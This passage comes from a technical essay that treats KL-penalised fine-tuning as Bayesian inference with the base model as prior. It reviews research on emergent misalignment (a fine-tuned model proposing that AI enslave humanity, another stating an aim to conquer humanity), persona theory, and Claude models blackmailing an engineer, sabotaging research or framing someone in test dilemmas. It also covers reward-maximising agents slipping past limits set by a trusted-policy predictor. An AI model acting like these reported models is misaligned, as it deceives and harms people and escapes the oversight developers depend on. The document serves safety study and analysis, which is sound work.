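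Another option is a mixture prior. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), a guide to borrowing information from earlier studies, adds a vague component to the prior, weighted by the probability that the earlier information is irrelevant to the new case.

The table gives the posterior mean in the running example with four emails and μ0 = 0. Each of the first three priors puts half its probability within 0.34 of the base model. The mixture gives 90% of its weight to the usual normal prior and 10% to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.

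| Average of the emails | Normal | Double exponential | Cauchy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.49 | 3.87 | 3.76 |

The four priors hardly differ near the base model. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) calls for this similarity when a heavy-tailed prior replaces a normal one. At a distance of 4 from the base model, the normal prior still discards half of what the emails show, while the Cauchy prior discards only 3%.

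On the baseball data, Pericchi and Perez's Cauchy prior raised the estimate for Clemente from .290 to .314 and lowered total squared error by 5%. Their best model lowered it by 7%. These gains are modest and come from 18 players, but the heavier tails did not reduce accuracy overall.

A user may also differ from the base model on only a few traits. With a single λ, the estimate for a user who differed on two of 20 traits moved only 9% of the way toward her emails on those two. Abba, Williams and Reich (2024), in *A Bayesian shrinkage estimator for transfer learning*, use the horseshoe prior, which suits this case. The difference between target (here, the user) and source (the base model) on each trait has a normal prior, whose standard deviation is the product of a scale shared by all traits and a scale specific to that trait. The trait's own scale follows the positive half of a Cauchy distribution,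 so it is usually modest but occasionally very large. As the observed difference on a trait grows, the weight on the data rises toward 1.

In one of their simulations, 40 of 100 traits differed from the source by about five times the noise in an observation. With one observation of each trait, the average squared error was 0.99 for the plain average, 0.91 for James–Stein and 0.76 for the horseshoe. With 10,000 traits, of which 1,585 differed, the errors were 1.00, 0.80 and 0.36.

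Abba and colleagues also report errors as high as 13 when they started from a biased estimate of the source, and conclude that an unbiased estimate is crucial. But by their own formula, the bias in that simulation would be only about 0.3% of each value, far too little to explain such errors. A simpler reason for caution is that the horseshoe assumes most differences are close to zero, which fails if the base model is off on nearly every trait.

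For the informality score, a KL penalty is quadratic at every distance, so it has the normal prior's growing pull. A developer could give it heavier tails by replacing λKL with

a log(1 + λKL/a).

For small divergences this is almost the same penalty, but its effective weight is λ/(1 + λKL/a), which falls as the model moves away from the base model. With a = 1, the penalty corresponds to a Cauchy prior. In the running example, the effective weight would drop from 4 to 0.44 once the model had moved a distance of 2. However, the objective can then have two peaks, and training that starts at the base model may stop at the nearer one. None of the studies above tried such a penalty on a language model.

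### A penalty that blocked learning

An experiment on a language model shows how completely the base model can override the demonstrations. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. One defense was a KL penalty toward the original model, here the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The penalty was computed on the fine-tuning data, mostly with a coefficient of 0.1.

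One experiment tested whether the penalty interfered with harmless learning by training the model to simplify arithmetic expressions whose operators could change meaning. In the easiest version, every operator has its usual meaning. In the next, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 is 8. In the hardest, plus means minus, minus means times, times means divided by, and the division sign means plus. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

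| Version | Untrained | Plain fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual meanings | 40.82 | 37.00 | 48.20 |
| Plus and times swapped | 0.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 |
| Intermediate | 1.00 | 34.30 | 1.00 |
| All four changed | 0.00 | 37.68 | 0.00 |

With the penalty, the model did better on ordinary arithmetic than it did with plain fine-tuning, but it learned none of the changed meanings. Its scores on those three versions were the same as the untrained model's.

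The same penalty did no harm on a second task, answering questions in Faroese. The untrained model scored 0%, plain fine-tuning 41.60%, and fine-tuning with the penalty 44.55%. Plain fine-tuning averaged 40.68% over five further runs, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the difference is probably more than noise, although the penalty result comes from one run.

A developer therefore can't tell from a starting score of zero whether the penalty will block learning. One difference between the tasks may be that the base model is confident in a different answer to 4 + 2, whereas in Faroese it may just be unsure or answer in the wrong form. Kaczér and colleagues call Faroese the more realistic test and leave open how often the penalty would impede real tasks.

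The penalty also did what they had intended. After training on harmful legal advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 25.29% of general questions without the penalty and 2.21% with it. Harmful answers to legal questions, the behavior the demonstrations actually showed, fell from 22.73% to 8.73%. A version of the model with 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern, with general misalignment falling from 40.83% to 5.83% and harmful legal answers from 31.33% to 7.67%. (GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.)

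Other defenses did not stop the model from learning the arithmetic. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples, equal to 5% of the training data, the model still learned all the changed meanings. They got the best results by leaving out refusals and selecting examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. On the legal data, this lowered general misalignment to 0.79%, while harmful legal answers stayed at 21.73%. Unlike the penalty, which discourages any change in the responses to the training prompts, the selected examples discourage only one kind of change.

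The effect of a KL penalty also depends on which prompts the developer computes it on. A penalty on prompts from other domains preserves behavior there without directly opposing the demonstrations. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that models trained with such a penalty learned to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on general questions.

### Do the formulas predict the failure?

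With an averaged loss and a forward penalty, a coefficient c gives the base model a weight of c/(1 + c), which is only 9% when c is 0.1. By this formula, the model's behavior should have been close to the demonstrations. Kaczér and colleagues varied the coefficient when training on harmful medical advice, so their results can be compared with the formula at different values of c. The last column uses the formula's weights to average the harmful-answer rate of plain fine-tuning with the untrained model's 0.23%.

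| Coefficient | General misalignment | Harmful medical answers | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% | 51.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 47.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% | 39.8% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.79% | 26.0% |

The formula greatly underestimates the effect of the larger coefficients. This may be partly because the penalty applies to each token. If an answer is harmful only when the model produces several particular tokens, the loss of probability compounds. The results for coefficients of 0.1 and above are what we would expect if each harmful answer depended on four to eight such tokens.

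Compounding explains the arithmetic results less easily. At a coefficient of 0.1, each decisive token keeps 91% of its probability, so an answer with ten of them would still have 39% of plain fine-tuning's accuracy. A score of 1% would require nearly 40 decisive tokens per answer, but the paper's sample problem has only four operations.

A reverse penalty makes failure more plausible. Suppose the only candidates for a token are the demonstrated one and the base model's preferred one, and every demonstration has the first. The first-order condition for the reverse penalty then reduces to

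π × (L − L0) = 1/c,

where π is the tuned model's probability for the demonstrated token, L is the log-odds of that probability and L0 is the base model's log-odds for the same token. With c = 0.1, a token with a base probability of 1% ends at 99.6%, one at one in a million at 69%, and one at one in a billion at 48%. If all four operations needed a one-in-a-billion token, the model would get all four right about 5% of the time, which would reduce plain fine-tuning's accuracy to about 2%.

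The formulas therefore allow near-total failure at 0.1 only if the penalty uses the reverse form of the divergence and the base model assigns extremely high probability to the usual meanings. Kaczér and colleagues write the divergence with the tuned model first, which suggests but doesn't prove that they used the reverse form. It is also unclear whether the base model's probability for the usual meanings would stay that high after earlier steps in a worked answer had used the new ones.

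The penalty may also have been stronger than its coefficient suggests, for example if the code summed the divergence over tokens but averaged the log-likelihood. But with the same coefficient, more than two thirds of the harmful medical answers remained, so the problem would have to be specific to the arithmetic task.

Or training may have ended too early. The model made one pass through the data, and the penalty may suppress an intermediate stage, such as memorizing individual answers, that the model needs to learn a new rule. Each score also comes from a single run, which may have been unlucky.

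Kaczér and colleagues attribute the failure to how far the new rules depart from the usual ones, which fits all these explanations. To tell them apart, someone could train for longer at several coefficients and record the probability of the first changed result during training. If that probability levels off close to the reverse formula's prediction, the penalty's optimum is the cause. If it is still rising when training ends, the model needed more time.

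In reinforcement learning, the base model overrode the training more gradually as the penalty increased. Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on grade-school math, which raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. With penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy after training was 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%. At the highest coefficient, the model was less accurate after training on 1,000 problems than before.

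### An overconfident base model

The reverse formula suggests that a base model's confidence can matter as much as the penalty's coefficient. The running example shows the same effect. Suppose the base model's emails vary less than the user's, with a variance of σ0² instead of σ². The part of the reverse divergence that depends on the means is then (θ − μ0)²/(2σ0²), and the prior sample size becomes

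n0 = λσ²/σ0².

If the base model's emails have a tenth of the variance of the user's, a λ of 4 has the same weight as 40 emails, so B is 0.91 for a user who supplies four. Under a forward penalty, the denominator of n0 contains the tuned model's variance instead of the base model's, so a low-variance base model doesn't inflate n0 this way.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* tested the effect of confidence on simulated robots. The reference policy, a neural network fitted to expert demonstrations, was most overconfident in situations far from those demonstrated. In one experiment, the researchers kept the policy's average actions fixed, at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance, and changed only their variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and the robots' performance stalled or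 collapsed. Smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

In another experiment, a simulated hand learned to open a door. Each version of the reference again had the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and only the variances differed. When the variances came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data, the trained policy succeeded almost every time. When they came from ordinary neural networks, the reference was overconfident, which kept the policy from improving on it, and the policy's success rate never exceeded 20%.

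The variances in the failed runs already had a minimum of about 0.01, so preventing extreme values was not enough. The reference policy needs to be uncertain in the situations where its actions are poor. A reference policy with heavier tails, based on the double exponential distribution, had the same problem, but milder.

Language models choose among a finite set of tokens, so the penalty grows more slowly as the base model becomes more certain. The pull of a normal reference grows in proportion to 1/σ0² as its variance shrinks, whereas the pull on a token grows only with the logarithm of 1/π0. But an email contains hundreds of tokens, and an instruction-tuned model can be nearly certain of many of them. Where the user's wording differs from the model's, the penalty affects a token in the same way as the joke. With λ = 5, five demonstrations raised the joke's probability from one in a million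 to only 9% under a reverse penalty, compared with 50% under a forward one.

A developer could soften the base model before using it as a reference, for instance by dividing its logits by 2. This halves the log-odds between any two tokens, so odds of a billion to one become about 32,000 to one. However, this softens the base model equally where it is right and where it is wrong, and the robot experiments suggest that the difference matters. A forward penalty, or a second reference model that gives the demonstrated behavior a reasonable probability, may be safer.

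### Signs that the base model is deciding

Before training, a developer can check whether the demonstrations are surprising under the prior. The difference between the average score of n emails and the base model's score should have a variance of τ² + σ²/n. In the running example with four emails, the standard deviation is 0.71, so an average of 2 is 2.8 standard deviations away. A difference at least that large should occur for about one user in 200. If a user's emails differ this much, a normal prior with λ = 4 is probably wrong for her, but it would be worth asking for a few more emails before weakening the penalty, in case the first four were unrepresentative.

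The most direct sign that the base model has overridden the demonstrations is that the trained model gives held-out demonstrations hardly more probability than the base model did, while a run with a much weaker penalty gives them clearly more. The demonstrations have to be held out because a weakly penalized model can memorize the ones it trained on. If neither run improves on the base model, the problem may instead be that the demonstrations contain too little information or that training was too short.

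If outputs change greatly with the penalty's strength, λ, the prior still strongly influences them. With four emails averaging 2, cutting λ from 4 to 1 moves the estimate from 1.0 to 1.6. With a hundred emails, it moves the estimate only from 1.92 to 1.98. A developer can also repeat the training with another user's demonstrations. If readers can't tell which outputs belong to which user, neither set of demonstrations is having much effect.

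She should look separately at the behavior that differs most from the base model's, because an average can hide a lack of progress on it. All the improvement in Kaczér and colleagues' penalized model was on ordinary arithmetic, but its average over the four versions of the task, 12.3% against 10.5% for the untrained model, looks like slow progress. Standard scores for choosing a prior can be misleading for the same reason. Two common scores, including leave-one-out cross-validation, were slightly better for normal priors on the baseball data, although Pericchi and Perez found that their best heavy-tailed models predicted the rest of the season better.

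For text, the developer can list the tokens in held-out demonstrations that had the lowest probabilities under the base model and check how much training raised each token's probability. If common words have become more probable but the user's characteristic phrases have not, the penalty is too strong for the part of her style she most wanted the model to learn.

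## What does the model do in situations the demonstrations do not cover?

More demonstrations reduce the base model's influence only on behavior they carry information about. For other behavior, the posterior follows the prior, however many demonstrations there are. If the prior correlates behavior in a situation the demonstrations cover with behavior in one they don't, the demonstrations change the model's behavior in both.

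Suppose the user's emails show how informal she is but never show her turning anyone down. Call her directness in refusals her bluntness, and suppose that across all users the two traits have the same variance τ² and a correlation of ρ. Put the base model's score at zero on both. Among users with an informality of θ1, the average bluntness is then ρθ1. Since the emails depend only on her informality, they affect the estimate of her bluntness only through the estimate of her informality:

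θ̂2 = ρθ̂1 = ρ(1 − B)ȳ.

The remaining variance in her bluntness is τ²[1 − ρ²(1 − B)]. The table uses the running example, with emails that average 1 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Emails | Estimated informality | Estimated bluntness | Remaining variance in bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

If the correlation were zero, the bluntness column would stay at 0 and the variance at 0.25 in every row.

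Suppose this user is an exception who writes informally but refuses people gently, so her true bluntness is zero. Each further informal email makes the estimate of her bluntness less accurate and harder to correct. At the start, the prior on bluntness carried as much weight as four emails. Once her informality is certain, the remaining variance is only 0.09, so the prior carries as much weight as 1/0.09, or about eleven, emails. She would have to supply about eleven gentle refusals to bring the estimate halfway back to zero.

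In a language model, such correlations come from the training text and from the weights that the model's responses share. One theory describes what they look like.

### Characters as the prior

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that the prior is a distribution over characters, an idea they credit to earlier writers. A model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining because it has to predict text by and about many people. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. At first the model's distribution covers many kinds of Assistant, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Training on a response to a prompt gives more weight to the kinds that would produce that response and less to the others.

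Marks and colleagues predict the effect of demonstrating response y to prompt x by asking, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" In a situation that no demonstration covers, the model should act as the characters that the demonstrations made more likely would act. If informal characters in the pretraining text are usually blunt, demonstrations of informality will make the model blunter.

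The outcome of training is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it further. Besides demonstrations, descriptions of the Assistant can provide evidence about it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training data contained no demonstration of this.

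### Emergent misalignment

The persona selection model offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first described in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security vulnerabilities. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. One answer proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Nature Asia's English release adds that the effect also appeared in an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it remains unclear how the behavior spreads from one task to others.

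In Marks and colleagues' account, the behavior spreads because a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's code is unlikely to be a competent and ethical assistant. Such a person is more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and those traits show in other conversations too. The same account also covers a harmless case, in which a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying there were 38 US states.

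One objection is that careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones, so the same theory could have explained a model that became careless and nothing worse. The answer depends on the number of examples and how often each kind of programmer would write them, as an invented case shows. Suppose the prior odds of a competent, a careless and a malicious programmer are 10,000 : 100 : 1, and they would put a given kind of vulnerability into 1%, 30% and 90% of their programs. After two examples, the odds are about 1 : 9 : 0.8, so the careless programmer leads. After five, the probability that the programmer is malicious is 71%, and after ten, 99.8%. But if the vulnerabilities looked like ordinary mistakes, which careless and malicious programmers would make equally often, the careless programmer would stay 100 times as likely as the malicious one after any number of examples.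 The theory therefore gives a firm prediction only if someone estimates these likelihoods before seeing the result.

This case also fits Bayesian updating poorly. After ten such examples, an ideal Bayesian would be nearly certain that the character was a malicious programmer, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about a fifth of the selected questions. Perhaps many of the training examples were near-duplicates that added little evidence, or the favored character behaves badly only some of the time. The model may also have learned insecure coding partly as a narrow habit, without a change of character.

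Studies of the networks' internals give the theory some independent support. Marks and colleagues cite an analysis of GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in misaligned versions of the model. Researchers could increase or reduce misaligned behavior by amplifying or suppressing this pattern. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a pattern the model already had.

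### Inoculation prompting

If a demonstration's effect depends on who would give that response to that prompt, a developer can change the effect by keeping the response and changing the prompt. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment with this technique, called inoculation prompting. The training data contained the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. When a user asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer is about as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely move from the prior, however many examples there are.

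Marks and colleagues compare inoculation, in which the training prompt requests the behavior, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying. It suits a developer who has to train on flawed data and wants to keep the flaw from spreading to other situations. It is less useful when she wants the model to show the behavior without being asked, because the demonstrations show it only on request.

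The same reasoning applies to ordinary demonstrations. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. If the demonstrated response falsely denies knowing them, Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to become more willing to lie in general, whereas a response that openly declines to share them does not imply such willingness. The user's emails can mislead the model when the prompt omits context. If she wrote a curt refusal to a salesman who had already contacted her six times, and the prompt is only "decline the offer", rudeness becomes the most likely explanation for her reply.

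### A correlation made to order

In the experiments on insecure code and bird names, the correlations were already in the pretraining data. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created new correlations. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated behaviors, mixed them with ordinary web text, and trained a model to predict the combined text. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 demonstrations of only one of the behaviors and measured how often the other appeared.

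A model was trained on documents about a character who was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity, and then on demonstrations that showed only the interest in quantum mechanics. It began to state that its goal was to subjugate humanity. Across three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, the undemonstrated behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of responses after both kinds of training. It never appeared after training on the documents alone or the demonstrations alone.

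The table gives the results of three further tests on the linked behavior. In one, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on a similar behavior that the documents didn't mention, such as a liking for eagles instead of owls. In another, they skipped the fine-tuning and asked for the first behavior in a prompt. In the last, they added documents about a different character who shared the linked behavior and also had a third behavior, then fine-tuned Qwen on the first behavior and measured the third.

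| First behavior | Linked behavior | Linked behavior after similar fine-tuning | Linked behavior after prompting | Third behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 0–9% | 56% | 100% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 0–10% | 47% | 71% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 0–4% | 45% | 64% |

This is the closest experimental counterpart to the example of informality and bluntness, and its controls make the result hard to explain except by the documents. No document described the first and third behaviors together, so the model must have linked them through the behavior they shared. The results don't show that the model represents characters as such, because any learned association between the behaviors would have the same effect. Real correlations are also likely to be weaker, because informality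 appears alongside many other traits, whereas nothing else in the training text connected rubber ducks with ending friendships.

Hahm and colleagues could stop the linked behavior from emerging by first training the model to unlearn it. A developer can only do that if she already knows which behavior to remove, and the model's responses showed no sign of it before the demonstrations.

### Where the theory may fail

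Marks and colleagues don't claim that personas account for everything an AI assistant does, and they consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only conditions the pretrained model on new evidence. One of their reasons is an experiment in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that said a coin toss would decide its task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variations, the pretrained model behind it usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. New evidence about the Assistant's character shouldn't change a prediction about a coin toss. Either the Assistant's traits had influenced text that wasn't the Assistant's, or training had given the network preferences that don't belong to any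 character.

Gradient descent also might not find the explanation a Bayesian would favor. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to simulate the usual Alice on most questions and Bob on questions about the Olympics. Both fit the demonstrations perfectly, but a lying Alice might deceive users about other things, whereas the usual Alice and Bob never lie.

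Large-scale reinforcement learning could weaken the theory further. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so their pursuit of a goal can't have come from a character in their training text. The more post-training a language model receives, the more opportunity it has to learn goal-directed behavior in the same way. Marks and colleagues did not find that personas became a worse guide to behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it is plausible that this will happen.

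The base model could determine how behavior spreads even if the persona account is wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a test question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. They also tried different learning schedules to find a model that fit the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

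### Predicting how far a behavior spreads

In the two-trait example, the estimate of bluntness always moves ρ times as far as the estimate of informality. The number of emails and the strength of the prior affect how far both estimates move, but only the correlation between the traits, ρ, changes the ratio.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar pattern. They fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on examples of unsafe advice or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in one domain, such as medicine. They then measured how often the behavior appeared in that domain and in others. They converted each rate to its probit, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become roughly −1, 0 and 1. The relationship was approximately

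probit(rate in new domain) = α + β × probit(rate in trained domain).

For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted all five models over a range of learning rates, training lengths and data set sizes. In 14 pairs, it explained at least 90% of the variance. The probits can be understood by assuming that each response has a hidden, normally distributed harmfulness score, and that a judge calls the response unsafe if its score is above some threshold. The probit of the rate of unsafe responses then tracks the average score. If training raises the average scores in two domains in a fixed proportion, the probits lie on a line whose slope is that proportion.

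Prediction was less accurate for a model not used to fit the line. The median share of variance explained was 94% for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. There were also exceptions, such as OLMo-3-7B, whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

Standard ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly affected the slope. In the largest model, it changed by at most 0.13 when Mukherjee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation or varied the weight decay. The choice of which layers to train mattered more for unsafe advice. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If the rate of unsafe medical advice rose from 16% to 84%, a rate of unsafe do-it-yourself advice that started at 2% would rise to about 21% with the steeper slope and about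 9% with the shallower one. The choice of layers made no difference for sycophancy, which appeared about as often in new domains as in the trained one.

Their main experiments did not include a KL penalty, and its effects may not follow the same pattern. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments on medical advice, a small KL penalty halved general misalignment without reducing harmful medical answers. The penalty also discourages changes in tone or attitude that the model doesn't need in order to fit the demonstrations, and those may be the changes that spread to other situations.

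### What to change besides the number of demonstrations

A developer can compute the KL penalty on prompts that the demonstrations don't cover. In the two-trait example with four informal emails, a penalty equivalent to 20 imaginary refusals lowers estimated bluntness from 0.40 to 0.09 and estimated informality from 0.50 to 0.32. A stronger penalty on both traits could also lower bluntness to 0.09, but it would lower informality to 0.11.

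Researchers compared seven ways of limiting emergent misalignment and found this kind of penalty the most effective. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medicine, using about 300 examples of ordinary helpful behavior. Mixing these examples into the training data did not prevent the spread unless they were weighted so heavily that the model learned less from the medical data. A KL penalty on the same prompts balanced containment and learning better than mixing, with or without the extra weight, or any of the more elaborate methods. The comparison may have been unfair to mixing, because the helpful responses came from another source, whose habits the model also had to learn. Every method involved some loss, as expected from the two-trait example.

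More varied demonstrations can address the gap. The same researchers trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it, but the answer was always right, so the data had no examples of how to respond to a wrong one. After training, the model was more likely to confirm wrong answers, even to questions about capital cities and medicine. Some demonstrations of the model correcting a user would have helped distinguish agreement with correct answers from agreement in general. For the user with four informal emails, one refusal reduces the remaining uncertainty about her bluntness nearly three times as much as another email of the usual kind.

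Demonstrations that show only what to do can achieve little, even when they closely match the situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that when the model acted on its own in these dilemmas, it tended to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

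Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas very similar to the test dilemmas reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the demonstrated responses also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A refusal without reasons could come from a principled character, but also from one that didn't notice the opportunity or feared getting caught. An explanation makes the principled character more likely, so each demonstration that includes one is stronger evidence for that character.

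Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice produced the same result with one twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader test of alignment than those trained on the dilemmas themselves. However, the rate was 19% without the final step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how the company wants Claude to behave. Rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

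A developer with access to a pretrained model can also change the prior. Before any training on conversations, Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large, well-constructed set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues mention similar results from another group, which added descriptions of good or bad AI behavior to the pretraining data and found corresponding changes in the finished assistant.

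These results come from a few fictional scenarios and a limited set of broader tests, mostly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. After training on synthetic dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Reasons, advice and stories may generalize further than demonstrations alone, but developers still have to test the model in situations the training left out.

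## Does staying close to the base model keep behavior safe?

A developer can't test a model in every situation, so she would like a guarantee that covers the ones she misses. A KL penalty seems to offer one. If the base model almost never does something harmful, a tuned model that stays close to it should almost never do it either. This helps only if the base model is trustworthy, because the penalty also preserves its faults, including any it inherited from personas in its training text.

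### What a small divergence guarantees

Let q be the probability of some bad event under the base model and p its probability under the tuned model. Sorting all responses into two groups, bad and not bad, can't increase the divergence between the models, so

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(tuned || base).

When p is above q, the left side grows with p, so a limit on the divergence also limits p. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, prove that q and the divergence alone can't give a tighter limit. They also quote a looser version that is easier to compute:

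p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

Suppose the base model produces the bad event one time in a million and the tuned model has diverged from it by 1 nat. The looser formula limits the tuned model's probability of the event to at most 1.69/13.8, or 12%, and the exact one limits it to 9.5%. Making the event certain would require a divergence of 13.8 nats. If the base model gives the event zero probability, the event stays impossible at any finite divergence.

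Still, 9.5% is 95,000 times the original probability. A limit on the KL divergence constrains only the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, so a model that behaves normally 90% of the time can use all of the allowed divergence on the other 10%. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) also considers a limit on the largest log-ratio. If no response becomes more than e^k times as probable as before, no event does either, so p ≤ e^k q. The table compares the two kinds of limit.

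| Budget (nats) | KL limit, q = one in a million | KL limit, q = one in a billion | Largest-ratio limit, q = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% | 2.2% |

A budget must also be large enough to allow the behavior the developer wants. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same inequality to show how far a model must move from the base model to give correct mathematical answers more often. Raising the probability of the user's joke from one in a million to 50% takes at least 6.2 nats, and a budget of that size would also let an equally rare harmful response reach 50%. This is the worst case, and a model would come near it only if training pushed it toward the harmful response.

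A forward penalty gives less protection. Under a second bound in Issa and colleagues' paper, an event that the base model almost never produces can reach a probability of about 1 − exp(−KL(base || tuned)), which is 9.5% at 0.1 nats. The forward penalty makes rare behavior easier to learn, whether it is wanted or unwanted.

### A prediction of a trusted policy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the guarantee fails for a different reason. Developers want to keep a model close to a trusted policy, meaning how trustworthy people would act, but they only have a model that predicts how those people would act.

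Training the base model on trusted people's actions makes KL(trusted || base) small, and the penalty makes KL(tuned || base) small, but even together these don't limit KL(tuned || trusted). Suppose trusted people never take a certain harmful action, and the base model gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches them. KL(trusted || base) is then only about 0.01 nats. If the tuned model copies the base model exactly, KL(tuned || base) is zero, but KL(tuned || trusted) is infinite.

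It is reasonable for a good predictor to leave that 1%, because its limited data doesn't show which actions the trusted people would refuse to take in an unfamiliar situation. Leaving a little probability on each of these actions barely worsens its predictions. But an agent trained to maximize a reward can find the highest-scoring of these actions and take them often.

A predictor that favors simple explanations is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior, so staying close to it restricts simple behavior least. Maximizing reward is simple because it can be described in a few words. If the reward is imperfect, behavior that nearly maximizes it may be very harmful.

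Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that considers every computable explanation of the data. An explanation whose program is L bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−L). The base model is this predictor after observing the trusted people. Suppose an event E occurs for the first time. For any level of expected reward below the maximum, some policy exceeds that level while diverging from the base model, over all its remaining actions, by no more than

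Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(T) + d bits.

K is the length of the shortest program for something. Here K applies to the reward function U, a test for whether E has happened, and a number T that encodes the target level of reward. The constant d is small, and a bit is 0.69 nats.

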